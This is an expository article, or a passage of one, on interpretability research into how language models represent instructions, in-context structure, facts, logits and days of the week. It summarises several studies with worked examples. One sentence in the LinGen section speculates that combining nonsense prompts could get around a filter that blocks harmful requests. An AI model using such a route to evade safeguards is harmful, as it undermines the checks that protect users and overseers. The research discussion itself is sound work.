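| Non-linear map | g(x) + b | add the square of the first entry to the second | (2, 5) |

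Each map was fitted on four fifths of the items and tested on the rest. The shift, which is a steering vector, explained the largest part of the change. The affine map added the next largest part, followed by rotation with uniform scaling. Axis scaling and the non-linear map added little.

The instruction changes which stories are close together. In the later layers, stories with the same emotion cluster together under the emotion instruction, and much less under the topic instruction. A shift can't produce this change, because (x + b) − (y + b) = x − y. A rigid map with uniform scaling can't either, because it multiplies every distance by the same factor, so the closest stories remain the closest.

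Suppose that under the topic instruction, two stories that differ only in topic are 4 apart, and two that differ only in emotion are 1 apart. After any shift the distances are still 4 and 1, and after a rotation and doubling they are 8 and 2. If topic varies along the first entry and emotion along the second, axis scaling by ¼ and 4 gives distances of 1 and 4, so the stories now group by emotion. Axis scaling can't regroup them if topic varies along (1, 1) and emotion along (1, −1). Multiplying the entries by p and q gives (p, q) and (p, −q), which have the same length, so both distances change by the same factor. The map's rotation doesn't help, because the fitting procedure has already used it to line the vectors up with those under instruction B. An affine map can still regroup the stories because it can mix entries. For example, the matrix with rows (2.125, −1.875) and (−1.875, 2.125)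 shrinks (1, 1) to (0.25, 0.25) and stretches (1, −1) to (4, −4).

### Swapping in the mapped vectors

For the causal test, Cheng and Kriegeskorte ran a model on a new item under instruction A, replaced the last position's vector at one layer with its mapped version, and let the model answer. For comparison, they also inserted the real vector from a run under instruction B. They scored the answers by looking for keywords. The more flexible the map, the closer the model's behaviour came to its behaviour under instruction B.

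The last two columns of the next table come from the paper's sample outputs for photographs. Instruction A asked whether there were people in the photograph, and instruction B asked how many. The columns show how often each map led to the same number as the real vector. There are too few examples to measure the result, so these columns only illustrate it.

| Map | Recovery of instruction B's distances | LLaVA-OneVision, layer 22 of 28 | Qwen3-VL, layer 27 of 36 |
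|---|---|---|---|
| Shift | none possible | 4 of 7 | 0 of 5 |
| Rigid, uniform scaling | none possible, apart from overall size | 6 of 7 | 2 of 5 |
| Rigid, axis scaling | partial | 6 of 7 | 3 of 5 |
| Affine | nearly complete | 7 of 7 | 5 of 5 |
| Non-linear | slightly better than affine | 7 of 7 | 5 of 5 |

In LLaVA, the shift turned "yes" into a number but left "no" as "no". The rigid maps turned "no" into "0". For one photograph, the real vector led to "10". Only the affine and non-linear maps gave the same answer, while the shift and both rigid maps gave "two".

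The model also did surprisingly well when instruction A was "What is the capital of France?". With the vector unchanged, it answered "Paris". The shift made it answer "two" for pictures with quite different numbers of people, but a rigid map produced the correct answers, "five" and "four". The affine map did no better in these examples. The vector must therefore have held information about the number of people, even though the question had nothing to do with it.

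An affine map summarizes an instruction's effect well, at least at this one position. But the language model computes each vector from the instruction and the item, so the good fit doesn't show that it multiplies by such a matrix. The small gain from the non-linear map is also weak evidence that nothing non-linear happens, because that map was a network with only 512 hidden neurons, too few to reproduce every affine map on vectors with thousands of entries.

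In Llama, a map fitted with a reworded emotion question predicted the vectors for the original wording almost as well as a map fitted on the original, except in the earliest layers. Maps fitted on one dataset worked less well on another, especially when fitted on EmotionalStory and tested on WritingStyle.

### Instructions and worked examples

A prompt can also set a task by showing solved examples. *The Geometry of Prompting* (Kirsanov, Chou and colleagues, 2025) compared instructions with examples in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. The model labelled sentences as joy, sadness, fear, anger or surprise. One prompt listed the categories, and the other gave between 1 and 40 labelled sentences. The model was more accurate with the instruction than with five or fewer examples. It did somewhat better with larger sets of examples than with the instruction, but the gains soon levelled off.

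To compare the geometry, they measured how easily flat boundaries can separate the categories. They projected the vectors onto random spaces with fewer dimensions and found the number of dimensions, D\*, at which a flat boundary is likely to separate one category from the rest. The manifold capacity is the number of categories divided by D\*. Five categories that need 50 dimensions have a capacity of 0.1, and if they need only 25, the capacity is 0.2.

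Examples raised the capacity of the sentence's own vectors in the early and middle layers, while the instruction hardly affected them. Examples had this effect even when Kirsanov and colleagues replaced the labels with arbitrary letters or swapped them, so the improvement came mostly from seeing similar sentences. At the last position, both kinds of prompt raised capacity, but examples raised it more. The researchers also trained a few vectors to insert before the text in place of a written prompt. These gave higher accuracy than examples but left the earlier layers nearly unchanged.

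Better separation did not always mean better answers. Accuracy ranged from below 0.1 to about 0.6 depending on which five examples the prompt contained, while the capacity at the last layer barely changed. Even in the worst runs, the categories were easier to separate than under the instruction. Even if the vectors form five separate clusters, the model answers joyful sentences wrongly when their cluster lies in the answer region of a token other than "Joy". A probe trained on those vectors could still identify the categories accurately.

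### Words on an invented grid

Llama had learned the concepts of joy and anger in training, but Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in their paper *ICLR*, gave it a structure that existed only in the prompt. They placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", at random on a 4 × 4 grid. They then took a random walk on the grid, moving one step up, down, left or right each time, and recorded each word they landed on. The prompt contained this sequence and no description of the grid. The model had to predict a word next to the current one on the grid, and they measured its accuracy as the total probability it gave to those neighbours.

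For each word, Park and colleagues averaged the layer-26 vectors over its occurrences in the last 50 tokens, then plotted the first two principal components. With enough context, the 16 averages formed a recognisable grid. To check this without relying on a flat picture, they measured the Dirichlet energy, the sum of squared distances between the vectors of neighbouring words:

E = Σ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖², over all neighbouring pairs i, j

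For example, if apple, bird and car are neighbours in that order and their vectors lie at 0, 1 and 2 on a line, the energy is 1 + 1 = 2. If the vectors for bird and car swap places, the energy is 4 + 1 = 5. The energy fell as the context grew and reached its minimum shortly before the accuracy began to rise quickly. Park and colleagues took this as a sign that the model learns the layout first and then uses it to predict.

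The model needs a lot of context. In a later reproduction with the same model, accuracy reached about 0.90 after roughly 1,000 tokens, or about 60 visits to each word. For larger grids, the steep rise in accuracy starts later, at a context length that grows as a power law in the grid's side length.

Park and colleagues also put the days of the week on a ring in a shuffled order. The usual weekly order stayed visible in the first two principal components, and the new order appeared in the third and fourth. With enough context, the model's predictions followed the new order, even though the usual order was more prominent.

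### Whether the model uses the grid

The reproduction comes from *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, ICLR Blogposts, 2026), which argues that the grid is a by-product of induction circuits. These circuits combine two types of attention head to repeat earlier sequences. Previous-token heads copy information about each token to the position after it. Induction heads then use this information to find what followed the current token earlier in the text. If "bird" once followed "apple", the circuit predicts "bird" after the next "apple". This is always a valid step in a random walk on the grid, so the model can do well without a map of the grid.

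Arditi tested this by setting the output of selected heads to zero:

| Heads removed | Accuracy | Grid in the plot |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.90 | clear |
| 32 random heads | about 0.85 | not reported |
| 32 strongest induction heads | about 0.40 | still visible |
| 32 strongest previous-token heads | about 0.30 | disrupted |

The third row is the most informative because the grid remained but the model could no longer make good use of it. Previous-token heads could also create the grid by themselves. They mix information from the previous word into each word's vector, and in a random walk the previous word is always a neighbour. Arditi imitated this by giving the 16 words random vectors and adding to each the average of its neighbours' vectors, which produced a clear grid in one step.

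If the original vectors have length one and are at right angles to each other, and each word has four neighbours, then after mixing the dot product is ½ for adjacent words, ⅛ for diagonal ones, 1/16 for words two steps apart in a straight line, and 0 for words farther apart. Mixing doesn't fully explain the grid, because previous-token heads work from the start of the text and the grid appears only late in it.

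*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four open models from the Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 families can use the layout for anything else. The models usually predicted a valid next word when they had to continue the walk directly. They struggled when the walk was in the user's message and the next word had to come in the reply, although the vectors matched the layout equally well in both cases. Induction would also explain why they struggled, because the text between the walk and the reply separates the current word from the place where the model must predict the next one.

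Lepori and colleagues then added examples of a rule, such as mapping each word to the word two steps below it. The open models got about 40% right on the 4 × 4 grid and generally less on larger grids. Some of them scored above 75% when the prompt gave each word's coordinates. GPT-5 and two versions of Gemini 2.5, frontier models from 2025 that reason in writing before they answer, did better when the words lay on a line but failed on grids. The Gemini models solved the task almost perfectly when given the coordinates.

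There is also some evidence that the model uses the layout. Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, mixed walks from a grid and a ring that used the same 16 words. With equal amounts of each, both layouts appeared in Llama's vectors, in perpendicular directions. They then made a steering vector from the difference between grid walks and ring walks. Adding it while the model read a ring walk moved the predictions about 45% of the way towards those for a grid. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

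Kowalyshyn and colleagues also replaced late-layer vectors from a ring walk with vectors from a grid walk, which made the model favour grid neighbours, including pairs that never occurred in the ring walk. This evidence is less convincing, because those pairs had probably occurred in the grid walk, and the model could have copied them into the vectors. The researchers conclude that the model both copies pairs and represents the layout. The steering result supports the idea that the model uses some signal about which layout applies. But most of the accuracy seems to depend on copying, and nobody has shown that the model finds neighbours by their closeness in the plotted grid.

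### Finding a fact by its place in the list

In *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, Zhou (2026) studied a more ordinary use of context. A prompt lists facts such as "Petra eats the buckwheat" and "Freya eats the amaranth", then asks what one person eats. Zhou's hypothesis is that in certain layers, the vector at the end of the question is approximately

h = c + aₚ

where c depends on the list and aₚ depends only on the position p of the relevant fact. Zhou calls aₚ the fact's address. If the question changes from Petra to Freya, c cancels and the vector changes by a₂ − a₁, whatever the names and foods are. Averaged over many lists, this difference is a steering vector that should point from the first fact to the second in any list.

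Zhou tested it on new lists of four facts without changing the question. The table shows how often the model gave the answer belonging to the target position.

| Intervention | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average difference from other lists | 84.1% | 53.9% | 36.2% |
| Random direction of the same length | at most 0.01% | at most 0.01% | at most 0.01% |
| The new list's own difference | 96.9% | 96.4% | 91.9% |
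| Average difference, in short paragraphs | 44.5% | 42.4% | 14.0% |

Adding the vector from the first position to the second makes the model answer a question about Petra with "amaranth", a word that was not used to compute the vector. The same shift gives a different answer for each list because the later layers can still read the list and retrieve the item at the new position.

The address depends on the position of the fact rather than the position of the name. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", Carol is the third name but belongs to the second fact. In each model, the vector was closer to the address for the fact's position than to the address for the name's position in at least 96% of such cases. Swapping two facts in a list also roughly reversed the direction of the difference.

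Addresses work only in a limited range of layers. In a test across Gemma's layers, the success rate of the average difference fell from 44.3% to zero between one layer and the next. In later layers, the vector increasingly carried the answer itself. When Zhou inserted a vector from one of these layers, taken from another list, Gemma sometimes combined the two answers. For example, "baked apple crumble" takes its first word from one list and the rest from the other.

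The evidence is strongest for Qwen and for short lists in a fixed format. In Gemma, position explained only 29% of the variation between questions. Earlier research that Zhou cites also found that, in long lists, models rely on the words themselves as well as position.

These results suggest that a model finds an answer by its position in the context, rather than by moving to the point closest in meaning to the question. In the layers where addresses work, a question about Freya's food shares its address with questions about the second fact in unrelated lists. If the two facts swap places, the address changes even though the question and its answer stay the same. Zhou describes an address as "a place in the context, not a meaning". The model still has to match the name in the question to a name in the list, and in early layers the vector mainly reflects the person named. But that match produces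 a position, and the model then reads the answer from the text there.

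## Building the answer to one prompt from the answers to others

Researchers can also study a model's geometry without seeing its activation vectors, using only its logits, the scores it gives to possible next tokens. They run the model on many prompts and put the logits in a table, with one row per prompt and one column per token. If some rows are combinations of others, the prompts share a structure.

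### How width limits the next token

The rank of a table is the smallest number of rows needed to build all the others by multiplying rows by numbers and adding the results. For example, the rows (1, 0, 2), (0, 1, 1) and (2, 3, 7) have rank 2, because the third is twice the first plus three times the second.

Each logit is a dot product wᵢ · h. So if a prompt's final vector is 2h₁ + 3h₂, its row of logits is twice the row for h₁ plus three times the row for h₂. The smallest Llama 3 model has final vectors of width 4,096 and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. At most 4,096 vectors of that width can be linearly independent, so the model's table of logits has rank at most 4,096, however many prompts it covers. For a million prompts, the table has about 128 billion entries, but all of them can be computed from 4,096 numbers for each prompt and 4,096 for each token, or about 4.6 billion numbers in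 total.

In *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017) named this limit and suspected that it held language models back. Models then had widths in the hundreds, and the researchers doubted that a few hundred basic meanings could be combined to express everything people say. Their model averaged several softmax distributions, which removes the limit, and predicted text better than the standard models of the time.

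More recent evidence suggests that the limit itself does little harm to predictions. Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, counted which tokens followed about 84,000 pieces of text in the training data of the Pythia models. A table of rank 2,560, fitted directly to these counts, matched them far better than the largest Pythia model did. It is unclear whether this would hold for many more texts. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, proved that a width of 2 is enough to give the most likely token the right probability, whatever the size of the vocabulary. They argue that the main harm occurs in training, where the error signal has one entry per token and passes back through the much narrower final vector. In the models they tested, this step removed 95–99% of the signal's size.

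### A table for longer answers

The softmax bottleneck concerns one token at a time. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) studied a larger table that covers whole answers. Each row is still a prompt, but each column is a pair made up of a continuation and a token. The entry is the token's logit after the model reads the prompt followed by the continuation, minus the average logit over the vocabulary. For the prompt "The capital of France is" and the continuation "Paris, and the capital of Italy is", the entry for "Rome" would be high.

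A row with every continuation up to some length contains enough information to write an answer of that length. One would look up the scores for the empty continuation, pick a token, look up the scores for the continuation consisting of that token, and so on.

The width doesn't limit the rank of this table. Imagine a model whose final vector is a single number, with an unembedding of 1 for "yes" and −1 for "no". Each prompt names a colour, and each continuation asks whether it was a particular colour. The final number is 1 if the colours match and −1 if they don't. For red, green and blue, the "yes" scores are:

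| Prompt | "Was it red?" | "Was it green?" | "Was it blue?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| green | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| blue | −1 | −1 | 1 |

Each column alone has rank 1, as the width requires, but the table has rank 3. With a hundred colours it would have rank 100. A combination of prompts that gives the right scores for one continuation can fail for another.

If the large table nevertheless has a low rank r, we can represent each prompt and each pair of continuation and token as a vector of r numbers. The dot product of a prompt's vector and a pair's vector gives the score for that pair. Prompts and answers then share one space, and a prompt's position in it determines its scores for every continuation.

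Golowich and colleagues measured the rank for five trained models: two sizes of OLMo, a Llama, a Gemma, and Mamba, which isn't a transformer. They took up to 10,000 prompts and 10,000 continuations from sources such as Wikipedia, scientific papers and computer code. For each continuation they kept 50 likely tokens, which gives a table of about 5 billion entries.

No real table of this kind has exactly low rank, but a low-rank table can approximate it. Any table can be written as a sum of rank-one tables whose sizes are its singular values, and keeping the r largest gives the closest table of rank r. In the trained models, the i-th singular value was roughly proportional to i^(−α), with α usually a little above ½. For the OLMo model with 7 billion parameters, α was 0.536.

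If α is above ½, a fixed rank is enough to reach any given accuracy however large the table becomes, but below ½ the rank has to grow in proportion to the table. This is because the squared error of the approximation is the sum of the squares of the singular values left out. Those squares are proportional to i^(−2α), so their sum stays finite as the table grows only if 2α is greater than 1. The smaller OLMo model had an α of 0.374 before training, so the structure comes from training and not from the architecture alone.

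This comparison with an untrained model matters because some regularities in logits are weak evidence of learning. *The Geometry of Language Model Logits* (2026) found that logits sorted from highest to lowest follow a similar curve in many models, and that the curve fits better when there are more logits. It also found that the fit improves in the same way for sorted random numbers.

These tables are "low rank" only in a loose sense. With an α of 0.536, the error in a very large table falls only as r^(−0.036), so halving it takes about 230 million times the rank. Golowich and colleagues also note that α tends to decrease slightly as the table grows, which makes it less certain that α would stay above ½ for all possible prompts. In a follow-up, *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025), they measured the average absolute error for another OLMo model. It fell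 as about r^(−0.1), so halving it takes about 1,000 times the rank.

The rows seem to reflect meaning. For a passage about an airstrip in Nigeria, the closest row belonged to a passage about a Canadian air base with a runway, and for a passage about a German U-boat, it belonged to one about a German floatplane. Golowich and colleagues also tested whether combinations of rows depend on the choice of continuations. When they shuffled all the tokens among the continuations to produce nonsense, many of the same combinations still held approximately. Different trained models also overlapped much more than they would by chance.

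### Writing an answer without running its prompt

If a combination of rows holds for all continuations, it should be possible to write an answer to one prompt by running the model only on others. Golowich and colleagues tested this on the OLMo model with 1 billion parameters, using a procedure they call LinGen:

1. Take 40,000 prompts and 10,000 continuations from Wikipedia, and a target prompt from a different passage.
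2. Compute the rows for all of these prompts, and use linear regression to find one coefficient per prompt so that the weighted sum of the 40,000 rows is close to the target's row.
3. Put the target aside. Run the model on the 40,000 prompts, add up their logits using the same coefficients, apply softmax and sample a token.
4. Append this token to all 40,000 prompts and repeat.

A toy example has two prompts, A and B, and a vocabulary of "ship", "sank" and "song". The target prompt is "Off the coast, a". Each cell lists the scores for the three tokens in that order.

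| Text appended | Prompt A | Prompt B | 2A − B | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "large" | (1, −2, 1) | (0, −2, 2) | (2, −2, 0) | (2, −2, 0) |
| nothing | (1, −3, 2) | (−1, −3, 4) | (3, −3, 0) | not run |
| "ship" | (−2, 1, 1) | (−1, −1, 2) | (−3, 3, 0) | not run |

The first row gives the coefficients 2 and −1. With nothing appended, both prompts make "song" the most likely, but their combination gives "ship" a score of 3 and a probability of 0.95. After "ship", the combination gives "sank" the same probability. The answer to the target is therefore "ship sank", which neither prompt was likely to produce on its own.

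In the real experiment, Golowich and colleagues generated five continuations of 15 tokens for each of 50 targets. At each token, they computed the KL divergence between LinGen's probabilities and the model's probabilities when given the actual target. For two distributions p and q, the KL divergence is Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ).

LinGen matched the model more closely than three alternatives did. The first used coefficients fitted only to the next token after each prompt, with no continuations. The second was the same model limited to the last five tokens, and the third was a checkpoint from the end of the model's first stage of training. The single-token version did well on the first token and then got much worse, as one would expect if the width limits only the next token. For a target about a person who "has been twice the", LinGen continued with "recipient of the Award for literary Excellence",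 while the single-token version began with "winner of the Golden Mapuhal Trophy" and soon became incoherent.

LinGen appends each new token to every prompt, so later tokens can depend more on the text already generated and less on the target. The five-token comparison tests whether this alone explains LinGen's performance. The model in that comparison uses only recent text, so it has the same advantage, but it did worse than LinGen.

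In a harder version, Golowich and colleagues shuffled all the tokens among the 40,000 prompts, and did the same with the continuations. LinGen's divergence increased but stayed below that of the alternatives. The text was often clumsy, but it clearly reflected information from the target. For a radio station in Oklahoma, two of the three sample continuations mentioned broadcasts to Tulsa, a city in that state. The shuffled prompts contained no coherent passage about such a station, so this information must have come through the coefficients.

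The experiment's main weakness is that, to find the coefficients, Golowich and colleagues had to run the model on the target followed by each of the 10,000 continuations. Only the writing stage avoids running the model on the target. They expect a different model could supply the coefficients, since the combinations partly carry over between models, but they haven't tested this. If it worked, someone might use nonsense prompts to get around a filter that blocks harmful requests. The experiment also used 40,000 prompts, so it doesn't show that a few hundred would be enough.

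### What the table leaves open

Golowich and colleagues proved that a model's table has rank at most d, for prompts of every length, exactly when a simple machine with a state x of d numbers can produce the same probabilities. At each step, the machine samples a token z from softmax(Bx), then replaces x with A_z x, where the matrix A_z depends on the token. B and A_z can change from step to step. The machine has no attention and does not reread earlier text.

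Such a machine can produce n random bits and then copy them if its state holds n + 1 numbers. With only two numbers, it can write a string of random bits followed by a final bit that indicates, with occasional errors, whether a hidden subset of the string contains an odd number of ones.

The second task also shows how little we can learn from the table about the computation inside. Halfway through the string, the earlier bits affect what comes next only by making the count of ones odd or even, so the table has at most two different rows. A program that keeps track of odd or even after every bit would have the same table as one that stores the whole string and counts the ones at the end.

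A low-rank table is good evidence that one vector per prompt can summarise how a model will respond to many continuations. But the table describes only inputs and outputs, so the vectors researchers extract from it need not resemble any activation vector. Mamba and the transformers process text differently, yet all have approximately low-rank tables.

In a follow-up, Golowich and colleagues proved that an algorithm can learn an approximately low-rank model from its logits in a reasonable number of steps, provided the approximation error falls much faster as rank increases than it did in their measurements. They then ran a simplified version of the algorithm on a model trained on children's stories. The resulting rank-4,000 model wrote readable but odd stories, including one about an upset young bear who "still soundly looked down the newspaper".

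### Distances between vectors and between predictions

At the final layer, researchers can relate activation vectors to outputs exactly. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, measure the distance between two final vectors by the KL divergence between their predictions. Let A(h) = log Σ exp(wᵢ · h), and let w̄ be the average of the unembedding vectors, weighted by the probabilities at h. If h moves by δ, the divergence of the new prediction from the old one is

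KL = A(h + δ) − A(h) − w̄ · δ

For a small move δ, this is about half the variance of wᵢ · δ, the change in each token's score, again weighted by the current probabilities. So a move that raises the scores of all likely tokens equally has almost no effect on the probabilities, however large it is.

In the earlier toy model, the unembedding vectors are (2, 0) for Paris, (0, 2) for Rome and (−1, −1) for Berlin, and the final vector is (2, 1). Moving the final vector by (0.1, 0.1) raises the scores of Paris and Rome by 0.2 each and lowers the score of Berlin, which was already very unlikely, so the divergence is only about 0.00006. Moving it the same distance by (0.1, −0.1) raises Paris and lowers Rome, and the divergence is about 0.0076, more than a hundred times as large. Ordinary distance between final vectors is therefore a poor measure of how much their predictions differ.

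The midpoint between two prompts' final vectors can favour a token that neither prompt ranks first. Suppose one prompt gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9, "Berlin" 0.001 and "the" 0.099, and another swaps the probabilities of the two cities. Averaging the probabilities gives each city about 0.45. Averaging the final vectors averages the logits instead, which multiplies each token's two probabilities, takes the square root and rescales the results to sum to 1. This gives "the" about 0.62 and each city only 0.19. Park, Nief and colleagues saw this pattern in Gemma-3-4B, where the midpoint between a Paris prompt and a Berlin prompt favoured words that fitted both, such as "the" and "called". LinGen also adds logits, so its combinations multiply and divide probabilities rather than averaging them.

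Researchers have used this geometry to develop a different way of steering. Their method moves h so that the average w̄ shifts in the desired direction, while the usual method adds a vector to h. When they steered Gemma from "maintain" towards "maintains", the usual method gave a good deal of probability to unrelated words such as "to" along the way, while theirs moved probability mostly from one verb form to the other. The usual method sometimes works nearly as well, depending on the concept and on how researchers choose the vector. The formulas apply directly only to vectors that feed into a softmax, so they don't give the right distance for vectors in the middle of the network.

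### How late layers arrange vectors by prediction

Earlier layers can still organise their vectors around the coming prediction. Haim and McNamee looked for where this begins in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B (*Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models*, 2026). They used 144 prompts such as "Two months from March is", preceded by a short introduction, and tried two kinds of steering vector. One changed the representation of the starting month or the number of months at the position where it appeared. The other moved the vector at the last position towards the average for prompts with a different answer.

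Changing the question worked mainly in the first two thirds of the layers, and changing the answer mainly in the last third. By the last third, the last position has presumably already collected the relevant information from the earlier words, so changing those words has little effect.

Haim and McNamee then tested ordinary text, using 1,000 Wikipedia passages in each of several conditions. They compared vectors from near the end of different passages and measured whether pairs with similar directions also led to similar predictions. This relation was absent in the early layers and appeared in roughly the last third, about where changing the answer had begun to work. The straight-line distance between vectors had no stable relation to the predictions, because the vectors also differed in length for other reasons. The relation between direction and prediction was also not consistent when the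 words in the passages were shuffled.

Another experiment with the months tested whether direction has a causal effect on the answer. In the late layers, replacing the direction of the last position's vector while keeping its length changed the answer. Changing only the length had no effect in any layer. The final normalisation partly guarantees the result about length. The finding that direction begins to match the prediction many layers before the end is more informative, because no formula requires it there. However, the steering results come from a single kind of task, and the vectors for the answers were averages over prompts that already led to those answers. The results show that late layers hold a usable representation of the month the model will give as its answer, but not how the model calculated it.

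## Days of the week as a loop in the vectors and in the answers

Days of the week are convenient for studying how the possible answers lie relative to one another, which Haim and McNamee's experiment with months didn't show. There are only seven days, everyone knows their order, and a question such as "What day is four days after Monday?" requires some arithmetic.

### A circle for the week

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) reports that in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the vectors for the seven day names lie in calendar order around a circle, with Sunday next to Monday. The vectors for the twelve months also form a circle. The researchers came across these circles in a general search with sparse autoencoders, which break activation vectors into simpler parts.

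A circle fits poorly with the strictest version of the linear representation hypothesis, in which every concept has one direction and a strength. If Monday is at the top of the circle, Tuesday and Sunday are at the same height, so telling them apart requires a second number.

To find out whether models use the circle, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Let's do some day of the week math. Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B got 29 of the 49 weekday questions right, and Mistral got 31. On 144 similar questions about months, Llama got 143 right and Mistral got 125. GPT-2 got only 8 weekday questions and 10 month questions right, although it has both circles, so having a circle is not enough to do the task.

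The researchers then trained a probe that reads a day's place on the circle from the vector at the day's name. They changed that place to another day's and replaced everything else in the vector with its average over all the prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as inserting the whole vector from a question about the other day. When they tried points inside and outside the circle in Mistral, the answer depended on the point's angle. Later layers can therefore use the circle to identify the question's starting day, but these experiments don't show how they add four to it.

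### One curve through the vectors and one through the answers

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, asked whether a language model's answers have the same shape as its vectors. They gave 49 weekday questions to Llama 3.1 8B and recorded the vector at the last position in layer 28 of 32, where they expected the answer to be complete.

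They first reduced each vector from 4,096 entries to 64 principal components. For weekdays this loses no information, because 49 vectors can vary in at most 48 directions. They then averaged the vectors of all questions with the same answer, such as two days after Monday and three days after Sunday, which gave one point per day. Finally, they drew a periodic cubic spline exactly through the seven points. A cubic spline is a chain of cubic polynomials that join with no sudden change in slope or curvature, and a periodic one closes into a loop. This loop is the activation manifold, and a single coordinate u gives the position on it.

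A second curve, the behaviour manifold, runs through the model's output probabilities. For each question, Wurgaft and colleagues added up the probabilities of different spellings of the same day and put all other tokens in an eighth category. They again averaged over questions with the same answer, then took the square root of every probability. The squares of the new numbers add up to 1, so each average becomes a point on a sphere of radius 1. Apart from a constant factor, the ordinary distance between two such points is the Hellinger distance between the distributions p and q:

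d(p, q) = √( ½ Σ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)² )

Taking square roots gives more weight to changes in small probabilities. Raising a probability from 0 to 0.01 moves its square root by 0.1, while raising it from 0.50 to 0.51 moves it by about 0.007. The researchers fitted the second spline to stay on the sphere, so squaring the coordinates of any point on it gives valid probabilities.

The second curve is also a loop. When the answer is Friday, the model puts most of its probability on Friday and much of the rest on Thursday and Saturday, so the distributions for neighbouring days overlap. The researchers did the same for months, letters of the alphabet and people's ages. Letters and ages gave open curves.

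They then measured distances between points on the activation manifold, both along the curve and in a straight line, and correlated them with distances along the behaviour manifold:

| Task | Possible answers | Correlation, along the curve | Correlation, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 7 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 12 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 24 | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 91 | 0.999 | 0.36 |

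The correlations along the curve are weaker evidence than they look, because any curve that passes through the letters in alphabetical order is longer from C to Z than from C to D, whatever the vectors are. For letters and ages, the researchers supplied the order themselves. A correlation of 0.999 therefore shows mainly that the spacing is fairly similar on both curves. The comparison with straight-line distances is also a little unfair, because it tests them against distances measured along a curve.

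### Moving along the curve

The interventions are better evidence. For every pair of days, Wurgaft and colleagues moved the last position's vector from the first day's average to the second day's average through 50 points, and let the model finish its computation at each. They took two routes:

- Straight line: h(t) = (1 − t)h₀ + t h₁
- Along the curve: h(t) = s((1 − t)u₀ + t u₁)

Here t runs from 0 to 1, h₀ and h₁ are the two averages, u₀ and u₁ are their coordinates on the curve, and s turns a coordinate into a vector. Moving along the straight line is ordinary steering with a steering vector.

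Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the probability moved to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. On straight lines, it tended to jump between days that are not neighbours. In some tasks, unrelated tokens got more probability near the midpoint than any single valid answer. Gemma similarly favoured words such as "the" at the midpoint between a Paris prompt and a Berlin prompt.

To put a number on this, the researchers measured how far each output distribution p was from the nearest point q on the behaviour manifold, using the Bhattacharyya distance:

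−log Σ √(pᵢ qᵢ)

The distance is zero for identical distributions and grows as they overlap less. Suppose one distribution gives Monday to Thursday probabilities of 0.45, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.45, and another gives them 0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05. For each day, the square root of the product of the two probabilities is 0.15, so the sum is 0.6 and the distance is 0.51. The energy of a path is the total of these distances along it. A path with low energy produces outputs like those the model gives without any intervention.

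They also ran the experiment in reverse. They picked 20 points along the behaviour manifold between two answers and searched for vectors that would make the model produce the probabilities at each point. The search started from a straight line and could adjust 32 of the 64 components. They compared the resulting path with the activation manifold using a version of R² that is 1 when the path lies exactly on the manifold and decreases as the path departs from it.

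| Task | Energy, along the curve | Energy, straight line | R², optimised path | R², straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

On average, the straight line had 2.8 times the energy of the curve. Part of this gap may not be due to shape, because the researchers replaced the entire vector with an average on the straight route but changed only the 64 components on the curved route, keeping the rest of the prompt's own vector.

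The reverse experiment is the more surprising of the two, because the search for natural outputs could have settled on any vectors that produce them. For weekdays, the search used only the outputs, and its path still bent towards the curve. For the other three tasks, the researchers added a small penalty on vectors much longer or shorter than those at the two ends, which may have caused some of the bending. The path for ages recovered the curve only partly.

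The same method works in two dimensions. Wurgaft and colleagues used random walks on invented layouts, as Park, Lee and colleagues had done. They tried a 5 × 5 grid and a 9 × 9 cylinder, with walks of 2,048 words, and fitted a surface instead of a curve. Distances along the two surfaces correlated at 0.99 for both layouts, while straight-line distances correlated at 0.90 for the grid and 0.81 for the cylinder. Moving the vector along one axis of the surface shifted the predictions up or down within the same column of the grid, while moving it in a straight line again made the predictions jump.

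This doesn't answer Arditi's objection that the model predicts neighbours by copying pairs from earlier in the walk. The model could have already finished copying by layer 28, and the surface could be how it represents the result.

The researchers asked the larger Llama 3.1 70B for the day of the week up to 20 days ahead, which makes the model less certain. Grouping the questions by the number of days gave a stack of circles, with less certain answers on the circles for larger numbers. Moving around a circle still shifted the probability from one day to the next in order.

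### Seven stops or a continuous loop

A spline through the points for the seven days also includes every point between them, whether or not those points represent anything in the model. If the model represents the week as a continuous loop, a point a third of the way from Monday to Tuesday should represent something, perhaps Tuesday's early hours or uncertainty between the two days.

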